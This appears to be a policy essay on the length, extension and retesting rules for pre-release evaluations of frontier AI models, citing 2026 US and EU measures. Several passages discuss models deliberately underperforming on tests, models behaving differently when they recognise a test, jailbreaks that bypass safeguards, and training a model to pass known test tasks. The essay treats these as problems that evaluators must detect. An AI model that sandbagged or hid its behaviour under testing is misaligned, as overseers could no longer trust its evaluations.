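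Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to give the details only to participating companies, but a few details leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government will limit which of its employees can use a model during the 30 days, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who gets access. Officials from several parts of the administration will take part in the review.

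These precautions reduce the risk of theft, but they may use up testing time. If the government takes five days to set up the secure environment and connect its tools, at most 25 days remain for testing. Involving several offices could speed up the work if they test in parallel, or slow it down if each waits for another's approval. People could tell which of these happened from the access logs, but only if they were allowed to read them.

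The secrecy is hardest on smaller developers. A company that officials didn't brief has to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms, and it can't tell its customers how long a review might take. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the governance consultant De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing dangerous models before release is reasonable, but argues that the government could publish the thresholds and time limits while keeping its tests secret. Export rules have worked this way for decades. They set public limits, such as encryption key length, so that companies can work out their obligations, while the government's assessment methods stay classified.

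Her comparison isn't perfect, because anyone can measure a key's length, but the hacking ability measured in a model depends on how hard the tester tries. A public capability threshold might also encourage developers to make their models underperform in tests. Neither problem affects the time limit, and publishing a review's maximum length and what happens when it ends wouldn't help anyone hack a power station.

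The government still hadn't published the framework by 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system and says the unknowns include which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so any restriction on sharing with Britain was neither total nor permanent.

The two months before the framework was ready provide the clearest evidence of how the government uses its influence. De Mooy reports that during that time the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. She describes a process without published criteria or defined timelines, in which companies probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. So even if an order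 gives the government no power to block a release, the government may still delay one. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May of this kind of improvised control.

In September the White House turned to company self-policing, and six companies signed a one-page accord on internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company should hire an outside auditor by 31 December and aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027. These dates do not set how many days an evaluator gets with a model.

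### Other rules on testing time

The EU's code of practice comes closest to officially stating how long evaluators need. It describes at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, as appropriate for most risks and methods. The US order offers the government roughly that long at most. However, the US period is for the government's review of cyber capabilities, while the EU period is for evaluations that the developer arranges across several kinds of risk. Because the code's figure applies only to "most" risks and methods, an evaluation could be longer or shorter, and somebody still has to decide whether a particular model is an exception.

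American states have so far regulated what developers disclose. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Neither sets a testing period. In California, a developer has to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day of its release, but it could do so after a week of testing or after six months.

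In Congress, the discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set rules for transparency, assessment and security testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. De Mooy says it also includes independent audits. Neither description mentions how long the testing should last. OpenAI's blueprint proposes that Congress set a time limit, and Amodei wants Congress to impose his waiting period.

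Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would change who controls the schedule. It combines independent testing with a government power to block a release, and it would have someone other than the developer assign the evaluators. None of these sets a number of days. The agency that could block a release would probably control the length of the review, because it could refuse to clear a model until the evaluators had finished. Even if Congress wrote 30 days into the law, developers would want to know how long the agency expected a good evaluation to take.

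Who chooses the evaluator affects the schedule, because a developer can choose the one that promises to finish soonest. Suppose three organisations say they need 10, 20 and 30 days to test a model. If the developer hires the first, the other two may offer to do it in 10 days next year, even though the tests haven't become any quicker. If an agency assigns evaluators, they can't win business by promising to be fast. The agency would also have to set their pay carefully, since an evaluator paid by the day would have a reason to ask for more days than it needs.

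### Comparing the five

The table compares the five parties that could set the schedule. The entries are judgements, and an agency's independence in particular depends on how the law sets it up.

| Who sets the length | Knowledge | Independence from developers | Speed of revision | Resistance to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best on the model | None | Days | None needed: it is the interested party |
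| Outside evaluator | Best on the tests | Limited if the developer chooses it | Days or weeks | Weak if it needs repeat invitations |
| Standards body | Good, drawn from many organisations | Depends on who sits on its committees | Slow | Moderate |
| Agency | Depends on staff and access | Good on paper | Weeks to years | Weak if the White House can overrule it |
| Legislature | Poor | Good | Years | Moderate |

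Developers can claim to know the most about their models. Nguyen writes that only the laboratories that build frontier models can see their capabilities. A developer also knows when the final checkpoint will be ready, and it can add a week as soon as it finds a fault. OpenAI used that freedom when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But knowing more doesn't correct a developer's incentives when they are bad. The firm in the earlier calculation knew exactly what each day of testing achieved and still chose 4 days instead of 51.

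Evaluators know best how long their own tests take. They can also adapt the length to the model, giving a minor update three days and a model with a new ability six weeks. In 2024, METR could tell that it hadn't had long enough with o1, which a general rule would not have shown. However, an evaluator may ask for too many days because the delay doesn't hurt it, or for too few because it wants the developer to invite it back. Having an independent body assign evaluators to developers would remove much of the pressure to ask for too few. To discourage inflated requests, the rules could require evaluators to publish a plan before they get the model, listing each test and how many days it should take. Developers and other evaluators could then challenge estimates that looked too high.

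A standards body could collect such plans from many evaluators and work out a typical figure. It could also give developers one number to plan around in several countries. The EU code and AEF-1 both use 20 business days, which shows that people can agree on a figure. But the match is weak evidence that the figure is right, because people who write standards read each other's drafts. Large developers can send the most staff to committee meetings, and a number that every member accepts may be one that inconveniences nobody. A standards body also can't force a developer to wait unless a law or contract refers to its standard.

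Unlike a standards body, an agency can see the records of every developer, including the ones that tested badly, and can use classified information. With evidence from 30 models a year, which no single developer or evaluator has, it could learn how often evaluators were still making serious discoveries in the final week of a review, then lengthen or shorten the period.

The events of May are the best argument against letting the executive branch set the length of the review. A president can change it after a few conversations, and the public may learn the reasons only from leaks. CAISI is exposed to the same pressure because it has no permanent legal standing. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that White House officials were concerned about CAISI director Collin Burns's ties to Anthropic, his former employer, before the administration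 pushed him out.

The pressure can also come from the government. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute feared officials could turn the process against companies in conflict with the administration. The worry is plausible, since the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over military uses of its models. An official who can choose the length case by case could give a friendly company 10 days and a disliked one 60, and justify both decisions on technical grounds. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, supports testing for vulnerabilities but told Engadget that no administration should have arbitrary power of this kind. A published rule that applies the same period to models with similar capabilities would make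 favouritism much easier to spot.

Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that stability will have to come from Congress, at least under this administration. A law would be harder to undo than an executive order because a company that wanted a shorter review would have to persuade many members of Congress instead of one president. Congress can also impose requirements that an executive order can't, such as a duty to give evaluators access.

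Congress is a poor judge of how long the review should be, though. Its members know little about running tests, and they rarely revise a law quickly. The EPA's 90-day period for reviewing a new chemical, for example, has not changed since 1976. A review length that suits the AI models of 2026 could be badly wrong within two years.

Drug review is one model for combining a law with a schedule that can change. Congress authorises the fees for a few years at a time, and the FDA negotiates new review goals with the industry before each renewal. This is more flexible than the chemicals law, but it gives the companies under review a say in the FDA's deadlines.

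For AI, Congress should set the legal duties and let an agency decide how long the review lasts. The law would require developers to give evaluators working access to their models, protect the agency's head from dismissal over a single decision, and set a minimum and maximum review period, perhaps 14 and 90 days. Within those limits, the agency would publish a period for each class of model and reconsider it every year. Lobbyists would then target the agency, so it should have to publish the evidence for any change, including how long evaluators had with each model and how late they were still finding serious faults.

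## When reviewers may extend the review

Suppose evaluators have 30 days with a model and find a problem on day 20. A ten-day extension gives them 40 days of testing, and the review ends on day 40. A clock stop halts the count while they wait for something the developer owes them. If the developer takes ten days to supply it, the review also ends on day 40, but the evaluators get only 30 days of testing. A fresh start sets the count back to zero, usually because the developer has replaced the model. The review then ends on day 50.

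Reviewers normally decide whether to grant an extension. They can also stop the clock by requesting something from the developer, and the clock resumes when the developer provides it. The developer has the most control over whether the review starts over, because it can change the model, or withdraw and resubmit it.

### How drug and merger reviewers get more time

The US Food and Drug Administration can extend its deadline for reviewing a new drug by three months if the company submits a major amendment, such as the report of a large new trial. The agency's agreement with the industry for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 allows one such extension in each round of review. Except in rare cases, the agency should extend the deadline only when the new material could lead to approval in that round. The agency decides whether an amendment counts as major, but it can't use this rule to give reviewers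 more time just because they have fallen behind.

An extension can lead to earlier approval. In the earlier example of a drug that took 23 months, the agency sent the application back on the last day and approved it 11 months later. If the company had supplied the missing analysis just before the deadline, a three-month extension might have been enough.

The European Medicines Agency's scientific committee has 210 days to give an opinion on a new medicine, but the clock stops while the company answers the committee's questions. The committee usually sends a first list at day 120 and often a second at day 180. Companies typically get three months for the first list and one month for the second, and they can ask for longer. With two pauses of typical length, the review takes about 330 days. Stopping the clock is fair because the committee doesn't lose review time when a company is slow, but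 it also lets the committee meet its 210-day limit however long the whole process takes.

In US merger review, the government can extend the waiting period once, and the companies largely control by how much. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and, in most cases, wait 30 days. Within that time, the agency handling the case can make a "second request" for documents and data. For most deals, the waiting period then lasts until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied, and complying often takes months. Only a court can extend it further. If the agency hasn't gone to court by then, the companies can merge, but they often agree to wait longer because they would rather negotiate than fight a lawsuit.

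A buyer can also give the agency more time by withdrawing its notification and refiling within two business days, which starts a new 30-day period. It can do this once without paying another fee, provided the deal hasn't materially changed. If the buyer withdraws on day 29, the agency gets about 60 days in total. Buyers accept the delay because complying with a second request costs much more than waiting another month.

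### Two unscheduled delays in June 2026

The US government delayed two developers' models in June 2026 without any comparable rules. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

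The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it on two legal bases. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might serve foreign military-intelligence services.

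Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that the government thought it had learned of a jailbreak. Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau issues such letters, later defended the decision. S&P Global quotes him as saying that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said these letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications.

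The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence. But the rule applies to specific countries, including China and Russia, and the firm says using it to restrict every foreign person is "without precedent". A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers.

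Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order. Bloomberg printed the letter on 16 June. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes it as a secret letter, issued without warning, that effectively withdrew a technology worldwide. The essay also raises the unsettled question of whether a company exports anything when someone abroad prompts its model and gets a reply. On 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo wrote to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026) that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls and raised important questions for other AI companies.

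On 26 June Anthropic said it could restore access to Mythos 5 for some trusted US organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick said the company had addressed the risks. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order.

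The order was a recall rather than an extension, since Fable 5 had been on general release for three days. It still illustrates why reviewers should have to give reasons. A developer can't fix a fault without knowing what it is, so withholding the details is likely to lengthen the delay.

OpenAI's delay came before release. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners and that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Stan calls it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch beforehand.

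OpenAI agreed and announced the limited release two days later. The request was not a legal order, and officials were still designing the voluntary framework. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability in the coming weeks, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. The company objected to making such a process permanent because it would keep the model from developers, businesses, security professionals and foreign partners who could benefit from it. Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". The restriction lasted about two weeks.

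Both delays affected customers' use of the models more than the developers' own. The AI Futures Project, which opposes delays that apply only to public release, lists the controls on Fable as a recent example. The order covered only foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American staff could have kept using the models throughout.

### What the 2026 proposals allow

Amodei has proposed a 60-to-90-day wait before new models can be used to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait, but Freedom Bunker's summary doesn't mention a cap on extensions or the grounds for them. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) understands the proposal to mean that the wait could get much longer later.

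If every frontier developer has to wait 90 days, none of them loses ground to the others. But Amodei says that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company could lose its whole lead if an agency made it alone wait another 90 days. Officials could therefore abuse the power to extend a single company's wait more easily than any other part of the proposal. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it.

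The agency might not need repeated extensions if it could block a model outright. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that under Amodei's plan, the government or licensed testers could block public release and internal training. An agency with proof of a serious fault could then block the model and keep extensions for questions that more testing might answer.

Anthropic has delayed its next model and says it will postpone training beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, according to The Straits Times. This extension rule is informal, and the decision is Anthropic's alone, so an outsider can neither demand more time nor object to it.

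Patel's amendment would bar a developer from using a model to build its successor until the public had been using the model for at least 90 days. He argues that a company that doesn't trust a model's safeguards enough to release it should trust it even less to create the next one. Under this rule, extending the pre-release review would also delay the developer's research. Extending a 30-day review to 45 days would move the earliest date for using the model on its successor from day 120 to day 135. This added delay would give reviewers more influence over the developer, but it would also give the developer more reason to resist an extension.

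Anna Wang proposes an emergency exception that would let an auditor shorten the wait before a model is used. In her example, a harmful model is already causing damage, and its developer has just trained a patched model that could counter it. The auditor could allow early use of the patched model, and a standards body or legislature would then have a set number of days to confirm or revoke that decision. Evaluators could likewise extend a review at once for one stated reason, with a separate body checking the decision soon afterwards.

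### Grounds for extending an AI review

The table gives suggested rules for a 30-day review of a frontier model. The numbers are judgements, based where possible on how long similar work has taken.

| Ground | Sufficient evidence | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Late or restricted access | Dated access logs | One day for each day lost |
| Changed checkpoint | A new hash and a comparison of abilities | 7 days if abilities are unchanged, a new 30-day review if they have grown |
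| Dangerous ability found near the end | A result that a second team can reproduce | Enough to leave 14 days after the finding |
| Different behaviour under test | A measured gap between obvious tests and realistic work | 28 days, if the developer opens its internal records |
| Failed safeguards | A repeatable bypass, found with limited effort, in the launch version | A clock stop until the fix arrives, then 7 days |

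Each of these grounds needs a precise definition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a 2022 US law requires companies to report "critical" cyber incidents, but the term still has no settled definition four years later. A rule that allows extensions for any "material" change or "serious" finding could have the same problem.

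The clock should stop when a developer provides access late, because the developer caused the delay and can end it. It should stop only for the work that has to wait. If biology testers wait six days for a version that answers their questions while cyber testers carry on, the biology deadline should move from day 30 to day 36 and the cyber deadline should stay at day 30. Developers also need a short time to answer ordinary questions before the clock stops. With a two-day allowance, METR's five-day wait for OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have stopped the clock for three days.

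When the weights change, evaluators need to find out quickly whether the model has become more capable. Suppose the old checkpoint solves 50% of a set of hard tasks and the new one would solve 60%. Running 200 tasks on each gives evaluators only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant rise. With 800 tasks on each, the chance is about 98%. A small test that finds no significant difference therefore shouldn't exempt the developer from a new review. If a large test finds none, seven days should be enough to check the safeguards again, since SecureBio took a week to do this for GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers would also have to declare changes to the filters around the model, because those changes don't alter the hash.

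The 14 days for a dangerous ability come from the same case, in which SecureBio finished its final report 14 days after reporting the gap in the model's refusals. Evaluators who discover such an ability on day 27 of 30 therefore need 11 more days, while those who discover it on day 10 need no extension because 20 days remain. Before the review is extended, a second team should reproduce the result to rule out a scoring error or a single strange run.

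Signs that a model behaves differently when tested are the weakest reason to add days of ordinary testing, because the model may keep recognising the tests. A single remark about being tested isn't enough evidence of such a difference, since capable models often make these remarks. Evaluators could compare 300 runs that are obviously tests with 300 that resemble ordinary work. If the runs are independent and the model misbehaved in 3 of the first set and 15 of the second, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Evaluators would then need records of how the model had behaved inside the company. METR's review of four developers' internal models covered a four-week window, so 28 days is a reasonable allowance. If the developer refuses to share the records, extra days won't help much, and the evaluators should report the question as unresolved.

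A failed safeguard should justify an extension only if it meets a set threshold, because AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, and every review would otherwise qualify. The rule could measure how many hours an expert needs to find a repeatable bypass, with a stricter limit for biological weapons than for minor fraud. The bypass should also work on the full launch version, since a gap in one layer may be harmless if another layer blocks the request. Under a rule like this, the government would have had to show Anthropic the suspected jailbreak in June so that the company could reproduce it.

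A shortage of evaluators is harder to deal with. The developer hasn't caused it, and the US drug agency gets no extra time for it. But under release by default, refusing an extension would allow the release of an untested model. Khan's time-limited extension is the better choice in that case, provided the evaluator can use it only once per model and has to publish how often it uses it.

### Reviewers who keep extending

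Suppose that during each 14-day extension, evaluators have an 80% chance of finding something that justifies another. Reviews that get one extension will average five in total, which adds 70 days. About one in nine such reviews will get more than ten. The evaluators may have a good reason every time, so requiring a good reason won't stop this on its own.

A cap could limit extensions of a 30-day review to another 30 days in total. Clock stops caused by the developer wouldn't count towards the cap, but evaluators could abuse those too, by sending new questions whenever the deadline approached. A rule modeled on the European agency's two lists of questions could limit evaluators to two rounds, with exceptions only for questions that arise from the developer's answers.

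The drawback of a cap is that evaluators may find something dangerous on day 59, just before the review expires. The expiry rule should then require the developer to delay release, so that the evaluators don't have to present the finding as a request for more time.

Evaluators should also state in writing the finding behind the extension, the tests they still want to run and how many days each test needs. If some of the evidence is classified, they can show it to developer staff with security clearance. Requiring written reasons would make it harder for officials to delay a company they disliked, and would make evaluators consider whether more time would change their conclusion.

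The developer should be able to appeal to someone outside the evaluation team. US merger law requires both agencies to have a senior official with no direct responsibility for the case who hears complaints that a request is too burdensome or that the company has already complied. For AI, a similar official could decide within five days while testing continues, so that an appeal wouldn't itself delay the release.

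### Developers who retest until they pass

Developers can also abuse repeated reviews. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. Over three independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Over ten attempts, it is about 65%. A developer that could withdraw after each failure and report only the pass would eventually get almost any model through.

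A stricter test can correct for this if the rules fix the number of attempts in advance. To keep an unsafe model's overall chance of passing at 10% across three attempts, its chance of passing each one must be no more than about 3.5%. Suppose the test requires a series of runs without a failure, and an unsafe model fails 1% of runs. A series of about 230 runs limits the model's chance of passing to 10%, but limiting it to 3.5% takes 335 runs.

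Evaluators could also combine all the runs on the same model. If it fails 2 of 230 runs on the first attempt and none of 230 on the second, it has failed 2 of 460 overall. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is then about 1.4%, so evaluators still can't conclude that it fails less than 1% of the time.

The 27% figure holds only if the attempts are independent. If the model fails the same task every time, repeating the test won't help the developer much. But a developer that knows the task can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. The chance of passing could then be far above 27%. Evaluators should therefore keep some tasks secret and use new ones for each retest.

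A developer that has repaired its model deserves another attempt, and the old failures shouldn't count against the new version in the same way. How much passing the retest proves depends on how often such repairs work. Suppose a repaired model passes 95% of the time and an unrepaired one 10%. If half of all attempted repairs work, about 10% of the models that pass the retest are still unsafe. If only a tenth work, nearly half are. The developer should have to explain what caused the fault and what it changed, so that evaluators can judge how likely the repair is to have worked.

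An auditor should record every evaluation, including any the developer cut short by withdrawing the model, and pass the record to any new evaluator. Otherwise a developer could withdraw a model on day 28 to avoid a bad report and start again with a team that knew nothing about the earlier evaluation.
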